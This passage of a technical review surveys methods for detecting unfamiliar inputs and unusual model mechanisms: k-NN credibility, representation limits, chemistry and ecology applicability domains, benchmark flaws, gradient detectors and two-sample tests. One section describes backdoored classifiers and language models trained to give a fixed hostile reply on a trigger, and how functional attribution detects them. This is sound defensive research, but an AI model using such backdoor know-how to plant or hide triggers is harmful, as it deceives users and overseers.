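α(x, j) = the number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j

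Even an ordinary digit has some neighbours with other labels, especially in the early layers, so the program compares the query's count with those of familiar examples. It computes these counts for a calibration set of 750 examples, using their true labels. The support for a label is the share of calibration examples that have at least as many disagreeing neighbours as the query has for that label. The method predicts the label with the most support, and the prediction's credibility is that label's support.

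Suppose a network has four layers, so each query has 300 neighbours. For a clearly written 7, only 20 neighbours have a label other than "7". If 600 of the 750 calibration digits have at least 20 neighbours whose labels differ from the digit's own, the credibility is 80%. For a letter J that the network classifies as a 7, 130 neighbours have a label other than "7". If only 30 calibration digits have at least 130 neighbours with differing labels, the credibility is 4%.

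Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on images from other collections and on familiar images rotated by 45 degrees. They compared its average credibility with the probability that the plain network assigned to its prediction.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Credibility | Plain network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
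| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel summarise the result as credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for a plain network, but credibility was below 10% only for the network trained on handwritten digits.

The two columns also use different scales. Credibility is a rank among familiar examples, so familiar inputs can score anywhere from 0% to 100%, and a cut-off at 10% would flag up to about a tenth of them. The plain network gave almost all familiar inputs a probability above 80%, so 33% is unusually low for it too. The averages therefore don't show which score better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

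The method ignores how far away the neighbours are, so an input far from all the training data can still have high credibility if its nearest neighbours happen to share a label. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) showed that deliberately altered inputs can also defeat the method.

### What the representation leaves out

A distance between representations can reflect only the differences that the network has kept. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this makes the whole approach unsound. The user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a distance-based detector measures whether the input's representation is far from those of the training data. An input from a different distribution can have an ordinary representation.

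To illustrate this, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that tell cats from dogs, and the model's representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing. They don't report the k-NN distance for this case, but no measure of distance can separate representations that overlap.

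Li and colleagues also looked for the same problem in larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier to separate the networks' representations of familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. Even with this help, the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. With a very large DINOv2 network, its AUROC was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear method might find differences that a linear one cannot.

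A second problem is that the differences that matter aren't known in advance. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average, but those directions made detection worse on other sets. A general-purpose distance has to include all of the directions, and the irrelevant ones make the relevant differences harder to detect.

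Estimating how common an input is among the training data doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x comes from elsewhere depends on a ratio:

p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | training distribution)

Suppose that input A has a density of 0.01 in the training distribution and input B has a density of 0.02. Another source produces A with a density of 0.001 and B with a density of 0.1. The ratio of the other source's density to the training density is 0.1 for A and 5 for B. B is therefore more typical of the training data than A, but also far more likely than A to have come from the other source. A detector that uses only the training data cannot compute this ratio because it has no estimate of the other source's density.

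One could instead add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers to train the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in this class, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds that some apparent failures of detectors come from badly constructed tests and disappear when the tests are corrected. This narrows Li and colleagues' claim without refuting it. In Balachandran's corrected tests, a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

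The argument also shows that failures are possible, but not how common they are. A network with three classes can discard almost everything about a dog, but one that has to distinguish a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds, must keep much more. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps. Their argument is a strong reason not to rely on a detector to catch every new kind of input, but a weaker reason not to use one that catches many of them.

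### Novel inputs and wrong predictions

A user may care more about whether a prediction is right than about where the input came from. A camera produces unfamiliar images at night, but if the model still recognises the cars, an alarm is a nuisance. Improving novelty detection can also reduce accuracy. Training a network to be uncertain about a large set of outlying images can improve a detector, but when Li and colleagues did this, accuracy on images with familiar classes but altered appearance fell by more than 10%.

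Chemists have long asked on which inputs a model is accurate. Their QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models predict a molecule's activity, such as its toxicity, from a numerical description of its structure. A model's applicability domain is the range of molecules for which its predictions should be reliable. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* lists five principles for validating such models set out by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One is that a model should have a defined applicability domain.

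The domain is often a limit on the distance to the training molecules. *Use of Cell Viability Assay Data Improves the Prediction Accuracy*, from 2008, explains why a nearest-neighbour model needs one. The model can compute a prediction for any molecule that chemists can describe in numbers, but it does so by interpolating between known molecules, which makes little sense if none is similar. Current software still works this way. *Titania*, a tool for predicting molecular properties, uses the threshold

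d + Zσ

The program calculates d by averaging only the distances between training molecules that are below the overall average. σ is the standard deviation of those same distances, and Z is 0.5 by default. If d is 2.0 and σ is 0.6, the limit is 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3, and the program filters out any molecule farther than that from the training data.

A prediction can also be unreliable for a molecule well within the distance limit, because the molecule may lie close to the boundary between two classes. *PROFIS*, a method for designing molecules, distinguishes this cause of unreliable classification from being far from the training examples.

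Ecologists face a similar problem when they use measurements from a few places to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, define a dissimilarity index for each new location:

DI = d_k / d̄

Here d_k is the distance to the nearest training location, and d̄ is the average distance between training locations. Both are calculated from variables such as climate, which the method first standardises and weights, and not from positions on the map. In one example from the paper, d_k is 2.46 and d̄ is 2.29, so the index is about 1.07.

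The program calculates the threshold from the training locations. The developer splits these into groups for testing, called cross-validation folds, and the program computes each location's index using the nearest location in a different fold. In the software package *waywiser* (2023), the threshold is the 75th percentile of these index values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the location with an index of 1.07 falls outside the area where the model applies.

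The index has the same weakness as the k-NN detector with k = 1. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), the index cannot distinguish a location close to one isolated training point from a location in a densely sampled region. The package therefore also counts the training points within the threshold distance.

These methods assume that predictions get worse as inputs get further from the training data. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested how far this holds for graph neural networks that predict a material's properties from the arrangement of its atoms. They divided each dataset by a chemical or structural rule, such as whether a material is an oxide or has cubic crystals, then trained the network on most of the larger group and treated the smaller group as unfamiliar. They ran 15 detectors in each of 264 usable settings,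 which came from combining five properties, four kinds of network and fifteen rules.

None of the measures did much better than guessing. Cosine similarity to the nearest training material did best, with an average AUROC of 0.531, but it exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. The k-NN distance with 20 neighbours averaged 0.512.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell familiar from unfamiliar materials using the network's representations. If the probe succeeds where the detectors fail, the representations contain the difference but the detectors miss it. If the probe also fails, the network has probably lost the difference.

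| Predicted property | Probe's AUROC | Best detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus (resistance to change of shape) | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.494 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Phonon (vibration) frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the first two properties to the detectors and the failures on the other three to the representation. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. A non-linear probe did no better than the linear one, so restricting the probe to linear boundaries doesn't explain the failures. For the first two properties, the probe beats the best detector by only 0.03 to 0.04, less than the 0.05 they require for attributing a failure to the detectors. They reach 0.05 only by comparing the probe with the average of all 15 detectors.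 The probe also found a clear difference in only just over a quarter of the settings for these properties, so in most settings a better detector would have had little to find.

The lost differences were often visible in the materials' chemical composition. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from coarse quantities, such as density and average bond stiffness, without keeping the details that distinguish an oxide. This is the same problem as with the cats and dogs. The older methods in chemistry and ecology have an advantage here because they measure distance in the input variables, before a network has discarded anything, but that distance can include differences that don't affect the prediction.

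Detection improved where the unfamiliar materials caused larger errors. In 153 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was higher on the unfamiliar materials than on the familiar ones. Among these, the AUROC of the cosine detector rose by about 0.18 for each doubling of the ratio between the two errors, and this ratio accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC. In the other 111 settings, the network did at least as well on the unfamiliar materials, so a perfect detector of novelty would have flagged predictions that were no worse than usual. Users can't use this relationship to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating the ratio requires the true properties of the unfamiliar materials.

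Yu and colleagues also measured how much a user would gain by discarding the predictions a detector flags. On their scale, discarding predictions at random scores 0 and discarding the worst first scores 1. The detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37. Distance therefore carries some information about error, but a user who relied on these detectors would keep most of the bad predictions.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

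The results for materials look much worse than those for images, where most of these detectors were developed. But results for images vary greatly with the choice of unfamiliar pictures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared the main benchmarks using one strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, and 21 detectors. The table gives some of its results, each from the detector that did best on that collection by that measure.

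| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB hard | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Species | 40.2% | 0.884 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are optimistic, because nobody can choose the best detector for unfamiliar images before seeing them. The best detector changed from one collection to the next, and the plain k-NN distance never had the lowest miss rate. The last two rows also show that a detector with a higher AUROC can have a much higher miss rate. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the miss rate is measured at the one the user has set.

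Part of the variation comes from mistakes in the collections, where some supposedly unfamiliar images show objects from the familiar classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts a miss. According to Balachandran, earlier work found that this affected more than half the images in some collections. The creators of NINCO and ImageNet-OOD inspected each image to avoid the problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled the inspected samples from eleven older collections. The miss rate on the pooled images was 12.2%, lower than on eight of the eleven full collections.

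Their own benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The unfamiliar images come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot succeed by detecting a different style of photograph. They are also deliberately difficult, since people had already mistaken each of them for a familiar class, so the 65% miss rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

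Rozumnyi and colleagues then gave the detectors names for unfamiliar categories. Some models can compare an image with any written name, so a detector can flag an image that matches one of these names better than any familiar one. With the correct names of all 522 unfamiliar categories in the benchmark, the best model missed 6% of the unfamiliar images. With names that a language model had guessed, it missed 51%. These models' representations evidently contain most of the necessary information, but using it requires knowing which unfamiliar categories to look for.

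The familiar data can also be contaminated with examples of the class meant to be unfamiliar. Balachandran found this when a detector tested on scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below guessing. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector was marked wrong for correctly treating them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC for the k-NN distance rose from 0.634 to 0.924.

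Balachandran proposes a check for this kind of leak that does not require retraining the network. When a class has leaked, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups can separate it almost perfectly, because the network has learned to recognise it, while every ordinary detector does badly. In a test with known answers, the check found 18 of 20 leaks and wrongly reported a leak in one of 32 clean cases. Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard combinations of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and it flagged one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar dataset. Balachandran attributes this warning to the similarity of the two datasets and not to a leak. The standard image benchmarks therefore seem free of this error, although someone who builds a new test from an existing dataset can easily make it.

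A more widespread problem is that detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar images may learn to recognise the collection those examples came from. For example, if house numbers always end up close to the class "ship", the detector can learn that images close to "ship" are unfamiliar, which is useless for any other collection. Developers usually train such a detector on one part of a collection and test it on the rest, which shows that it hasn't memorised individual images but doesn't reveal this problem.

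Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect by testing each detector in two ways. In the usual test, they trained the detector on half of the collection they tested it on. In the stricter test, they trained it on all the other collections. For comparison, they included a distance-based score that is not trained on unfamiliar images.

| Familiar images | Detector | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, new collection |
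|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Learns nothing from unfamiliar images | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet | Linear fit to the representations | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | Learns nothing from unfamiliar images | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear fit to the representations | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the detector lost about three-quarters of its gain from learning when tested on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, it performed worse with learning than without it. The loss was much smaller for detectors without information about which class an image was close to. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection, as many papers do, did not inflate the results in this way.

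Apart from the choice of k, the k-NN detector learns only from familiar data, so its results should be largely unaffected by overlap between the unfamiliar data used in training and in testing. This also puts it at a disadvantage against detectors that train on unfamiliar data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.948 for a new detector on CIFAR-10, against 0.897 for the k-NN distance. But the last stage of the new detector had trained on 5,000 house-number images, and the test included other images from the same collection, so some of its lead may come from recognising house numbers.

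The same objection applies to the classifiers that Li, Yu, Balachandran and their colleagues use to show how much information a representation contains. Each classifier learns from the same kind of unfamiliar data it is tested on. These classifiers show that the information is present, but a detector that has to work on any unfamiliar input probably could not recover all of it.

### False alarms when shifted inputs are rare

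The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common shifted inputs are, although its AUROC and miss rate do not. Suppose that 1% of inputs are shifted, and that a detector catches 95% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 shifted ones and also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, or about 16%.

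In general, if π is the share of inputs that are shifted, c the share of these that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to the same detector.

| Shifted inputs | Alarms per 10,000 inputs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 95% |

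Benchmarks often contain about as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones, as in the last row. A hospital that has just installed a model might be closer to the second row. A catch rate of 95% is also optimistic. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a miss rate of 16.9% on NINCO, and at that rate 14% of alarms would be right when 1% of inputs are shifted. At the 65% miss rate they found on their own benchmark, less than 7% would be right.

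Catching more shifted inputs barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, because most alarms come from familiar inputs. With a 5% false-alarm rate, even a detector that caught every shifted input would be right in only 17% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be right at a catch rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%. That requires a higher threshold, which usually makes the detector miss more shifted inputs.

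If the detector is meant to catch wrong predictions, π and c should refer to wrong predictions instead of shifted inputs. An alarm on a familiar input then counts as right if the prediction is wrong, and an alarm on a shifted input counts as false if the prediction is correct. A model that is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs gives the detector far more cases to find than a shift in 1% of inputs does.

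## Gradients and influence scores as signs of abnormal inputs

The k-NN detector compares a new input with the training data only by its representation. A gradient also depends on how the model's parameters turn that representation into an answer, so it may reveal abnormalities that the distance doesn't show. But a loss gradient requires a correct label, which a new input doesn't have. A detector must substitute something for the label, and that choice determines what the gradient measures.

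### Replacing the missing label

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability. For C classes, the loss is

L = −(1/C) Σ ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Their detector, GradNorm, scores an input by the size of the resulting gradient. It treats a small gradient as a sign of an unfamiliar input, because a hesitant prediction is already close to uniform. GradNorm can use all the parameters, one block of them or only the last layer's, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes.

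Another option is to treat the model's own prediction as the correct label. A confident prediction then has a small loss and a small gradient, so unfamiliar inputs should have larger gradients than familiar ones. A detector can also use the gradient of an output, such as the highest class score, which requires no label.

In the last layer, the gradient of the loss is the prediction error times the representation, while the gradient of a class score is just the representation. Suppose a model has four classes, and the absolute values of the numbers in an input's representation add up to 10. The table gives the sum of the gradient's absolute values for a confident and a hesitant prediction, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes.

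| Probability of the predicted class | Uniform target | Predicted label | Highest class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 14.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 12.0 | 10 |

Larger and smaller gradients can both be signs of abnormal inputs, depending on the target used to compute them. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) generates labels for unlabelled data and associates shifted data with larger gradients, whereas GradNorm, which uses a different target, associates unfamiliar inputs with smaller ones.

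In the last layer, the size of either loss gradient depends only on the model's confidence and the size of the representation. The representation does help, since Huang and colleagues found that the gradient's size worked better than the loss alone. But an unfamiliar input's gradient can look the same as a familiar input's if the model is confidently wrong about the unfamiliar one.

Output gradients can help test which features a model's confidence depends on. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) take the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the representation instead of the parameters. They set to zero the 5% of features that most affect the score, then estimate the new class scores. They reason that confidence in an unfamiliar input often depends on a few accidental matches, so removing those features should make it fall sharply. On CIFAR-10, their detector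 missed 7.9% of unfamiliar images, compared with 17.4% for k-NN. On CIFAR-100, it missed 23.2%, compared with 41.5% for k-NN.

### GradPCA: the directions that training gradients span

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the direction of the output gradient instead of its size. In a well-trained classifier, examples of the same class tend to have similar gradients, while gradients from different classes are only weakly related. The gradients of a ten-class model therefore lie close to a space with about ten dimensions, even though each gradient has one number per parameter.

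GradPCA first averages the training gradients within each class. It then subtracts the overall average, ḡ, and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the class averages differ. For a new input with gradient g, the score is the share of its length that lies in those directions:

s = ‖P(g − ḡ)‖ / ‖g − ḡ‖

Here P keeps only the part of a gradient that lies in the chosen directions. Suppose the training gradients vary only in the first two of three dimensions. If g − ḡ is (3, 4, 0), the score is 1. If it is (3, 4, 12), the part in the chosen directions has length 5 and the whole vector has length 13, so the score is 5/13, or about 0.38. GradPCA flags inputs with low scores.

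Seleznova and colleagues prove that if the gradient is continuous and every familiar input's gradient lies exactly in this space, any input whose gradient lies outside it is unfamiliar. But an unfamiliar input's gradient can also lie inside the space. Real training gradients lie only approximately in it, so a developer still has to choose a threshold.

The paper tests networks first trained on a larger, more general collection of images ("pretrained") and networks trained only on the familiar images. The table gives the average AUROC over several collections of unfamiliar images.

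| Familiar images | Network | GradPCA | k-NN | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.990 (k-NN) |
| CIFAR-10 | Not pretrained | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.971 (GAIA) |
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.954 (kernel PCA) |
| ImageNet | Pretrained | 0.821 | 0.730 | 0.788 (kernel PCA) |
| ImageNet | Not pretrained | 0.902 | 0.613 | 0.917 (DICE) |

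GradPCA's main strength is consistency. It never did as badly as DICE, the best existing detector in the last row, did on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network. DICE's AUROC there was only 0.35, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

GradPCA's lead over k-NN on ImageNet is less convincing. Seleznova and colleagues used the whole training set for GradPCA but, to save time, only 10,000 training images for k-NN, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes, with the ten nearest neighbours. With so few images per class, many test images from those classes must have looked unfamiliar.

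GradPCA beat every existing detector on the pretrained ImageNet network but still missed 66% of unfamiliar images. On the CIFAR-10 network without pretraining, it missed 49% of house numbers. Seleznova and colleagues found that methods based on the structure of familiar data generally do better with pretrained networks, while methods that look for irregular behaviour generally do better without pretraining. GradPCA also needs labelled training data and works only for classifiers.

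By default, GradPCA uses only the weights of the final classification layer. The gradient of a class score with respect to those weights is just the representation, so this version has little information that k-NN lacks. Gradients in earlier layers also depend on the inputs to those layers, which can include details that the final representation has lost. On the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, using more of the parameters cut GradPCA's miss rate from 20% to 10%. A variant that needs more computation, because it finds the directions from individual gradients instead of class averages, reached 3%, compared with 5% for k-NN.

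### Functional attribution: shared responses to small changes

An input can also be abnormal because of how the model arrives at its answer. Suppose someone has tampered with a classifier's training data so that the classifier labels any picture with a certain faint pattern "aeroplane". A photograph of a frog with that pattern is still a fairly ordinary photograph, but the model no longer uses the frog's features to classify it. Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

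Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for unusual mechanisms of this kind. If two inputs rely on the same parts of a model, a small change to its parameters should affect both in a similar way. Their method needs a set of trusted examples, on which the model is known to work normally, but no access to the training data. It has five steps:

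1. Label every input, trusted or new, with the model's own prediction.
2. Starting from the trained parameters, take many small random steps. A pull towards low loss on a separate group of trusted examples, and another towards the original parameters, keep the model close to where it started.
3. After each step, record the loss on every trusted example and every new input.
4. Calculate how strongly each new input's losses correlate with those of each trusted example.
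5. Average the correlations, or average them within each class and keep the highest average. Flag the input if the result is low.

Suppose that a trusted aeroplane image has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after each of four steps. Another aeroplane image has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which are twice as large at every step, so the correlation is 1. The frog image with the trigger has losses of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and its correlation with the trusted aeroplane image is 0. If the frog image correlates no better with any other trusted example, the method flags it.

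This procedure is closely related to influence functions. If the random steps have moved the parameters by δ, the loss on a trusted example z changes by approximately ∇L(z) · δ, and the loss on the query q by ∇L(q) · δ. The covariance of these two changes is

Cov(L(z), L(q)) ≈ ∇L(z) · Σ ∇L(q)

where Σ describes how far the parameters vary in each direction. They vary little where the loss on the trusted examples curves steeply and more where it is flat. Near a minimum,

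Σ ≈ (βH + γI)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian of the trusted loss, β is the strength of the pull towards low loss and γ is the strength of the pull towards the original parameters. For two parameters with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, setting β to 1 and γ to 0.1 gives variances of about 0.1 and 5. The covariance is therefore a gradient dot product weighted by inverse curvature, as in the damped influence formula. The random steps replace the inversion of the Hessian. This version is called a Bayesian influence function, because it treats the parameters as a probability distribution instead of a single point.

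Lyons Keenan and colleagues present this derivation as geometric intuition, since it assumes a well-behaved minimum that real networks lack. They generally use correlation instead of covariance, because losses on abnormal inputs tend to fluctuate more, and a large fluctuation can dominate the covariance. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar sensitivity in unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the steepest curvature of the loss was about 200 on familiar images, 1,200 on unfamiliar but similar ones and 3,400 on very different ones. They used this difference to build a detector that needs little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

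A backdoor may produce low correlations because a hidden rule that leaves ordinary predictions intact should mostly use directions in which the parameters can change without affecting those predictions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared length of ordinary gradients, but it took 1,605 directions to contain 90% for inputs with the trigger. They have not checked whether the same holds in large models.

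### Results on backdoors

The main image test covered 25 combinations of four datasets and seven kinds of backdoor. In each case, 5% of the training data had been altered. The test scores a defence with a defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

If the backdoor's success rate or the model's accuracy rises instead of falling, its fall counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

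Functional attribution had a mean rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best method. The 0.93 came from the best of three versions, but the other two also beat STRIP, with 0.89 and 0.91. All these ratings are optimistic because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating on the test data. The advantage also shrank when the backdoor was rarer in training. With 0.1% of the data altered, functional attribution had 0.63 and STRIP had 0.59.

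The mean rating rose to 0.97 when all the test inputs were available at once. This version also compares the new inputs with one another, so many inputs with the same trigger can form a recognisable group. A single triggered input among ordinary ones would not form such a group.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the language model Gemma 2 2B to give a fixed hostile reply when the prompt contained a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. In one version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982 on this task, while the best detector based on representations had 0.761. Functional attribution's AUROC was above 0.98 in every language-model test, including those with the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

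These high scores don't isolate the mechanism, because the two groups' replies also differ. The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, and the hostile reply was always the same short sentence, so a search for that sentence would also have separated the groups.

Another experiment removes this difference. A language model learned to judge sums as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, and to answer only "True" or "False". Alice adds correctly, while Bob increases the first digit of every sum by one, so he thinks 12 + 14 = 36. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the version that compares all inputs at once separated Bob's examples perfectly. This is better evidence that functional attribution responds to the rule the model applies. But the prompts also named the character, so a simpler detector could have told the inputs apart.

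### Unfamiliar inputs and unusual mechanisms

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on ordinary unfamiliar images. They recorded changes in all the class probabilities instead of the loss on the predicted label, because predictions for such images are often spread over several classes. They call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary. The table gives the AUROC for their method and for k-NN.

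| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | k-NN | Functional attribution, one input at a time | Functional attribution, all inputs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.930 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.802 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.862 |

Functional attribution did worse than k-NN in all four comparisons when it scored one input at a time, as k-NN does. It beat k-NN only on very different images, and only when all the test inputs were available.

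This result is plausible for a method that compares mechanisms. The network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs and cats almost identically. If it also classified them by the same features, the dogs were unfamiliar inputs handled by a normal mechanism, and we would not expect functional attribution to flag them. The frog with the trigger is the opposite case, a fairly familiar input handled by an unfamiliar mechanism.

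The detectors therefore respond to different signals. The k-NN distance can catch an unfamiliar input if the network represents it differently from familiar ones, and GradPCA can catch one if the model's output depends on the parameters in an unusual way. GradNorm responds mainly to uncertain predictions, so it is poorly suited to detecting a backdoor that produces a confident answer. Functional attribution can catch an unusual mechanism even when the answer is confident, but a low attribution score shows only that the trusted examples don't account for the model's behaviour. An input can also get a low score because the model uses a legitimate but rare rule that no trusted example relies on.

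### What the detectors cost

GradPCA needs one pass through the training data, which took 90 minutes for ImageNet on one graphics processor. It then checked 103 to 128 images per second, slightly more than k-NN with a reduced set of 10,000 images. A detector that used only the model's output probabilities checked more than 450 per second. Storing GradPCA's directions for 1,000 classes takes up to 7.5 gigabytes.

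Functional attribution is much slower because it computes the loss on every input after every random step. With 2,000 steps, it took about 0.12 seconds per image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that 250 steps were nearly as accurate, which would reduce this to about 0.015 seconds. For Gemma 2 2B, it took 12 seconds per example with 1,000 steps, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on representations. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds.

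The trusted set can be small. In one image test, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the developer must know that the model handles these examples normally, and correct answers alone don't guarantee that. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

To limit computation, Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest checking every input with a lightweight detector and using functional attribution only on those it flags. The detector must then flag inputs readily, because if it misses an input that triggers an unusual mechanism, functional attribution will never be run on that input.

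## Finding and describing a shift between two datasets

Some shifts, such as the rise in influenza cases during an epidemic, change a whole population without making any single input unusual. A distance threshold for single inputs would miss such a change, but a two-sample test could detect it by comparing many new patients with many old ones. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution.

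### Counting neighbours from the same sample

A two-sample test that Schilling and Henze developed in the 1980s uses only nearest neighbours. It pools the old and new data, finds each point's nearest neighbour, and counts how often the two come from the same sample. If the new data differ from the old, new points will tend to lie near other new points, and the share of same-sample neighbours will rise.

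In a pool of 100 old and 100 new inputs with no shift between them, a point's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be any of the other 199 points. Of these, 99 come from the point's own sample, so the expected share of nearest neighbours from the same sample is 99/199, or about 49.7%.

Suppose the observed share is 65%, or 130 of the 200 points. This could happen if about 46 of the new inputs were of a kind absent from the old data and the other 54 were ordinary. Nearly all of the 46 would have a neighbour from their own sample. Among the remaining 154 points, each old one would have an old neighbour with probability 99/153, and each ordinary new one would have a new neighbour with probability 53/153. The expected count is 46 + 64.7 + 18.7, or about 129. But a smaller change that affects every input could also produce 65%, so we can't tell from the share alone what kind of shift has occurred.

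Judging whether 65% could be chance also takes care, because the 200 results may not be independent. If they were, like coin tosses, the share would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and 65% would be more than four standard deviations above the expected value. But if B is A's nearest neighbour, A is often B's, and then the two results are always the same. If every point belonged to such a pair, there would be only 100 separate results, the standard deviation would be about 5 points, and 65% would be only three standard deviations above the expected value.

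A permutation test accounts for this dependence. The program leaves every point where it is, randomly reassigns the 100 "old" and 100 "new" labels, and recalculates the share. It might repeat this 999 times. If 4 of the shuffled shares are 65% or higher, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, where the added ones count the original labelling. A share this high would therefore be rare without a shift.

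Shuffling individual points works only if the points are independent. Scans of the same patient will often be each other's nearest neighbours even without a shift, so the program should keep each patient's scans together when it shuffles.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

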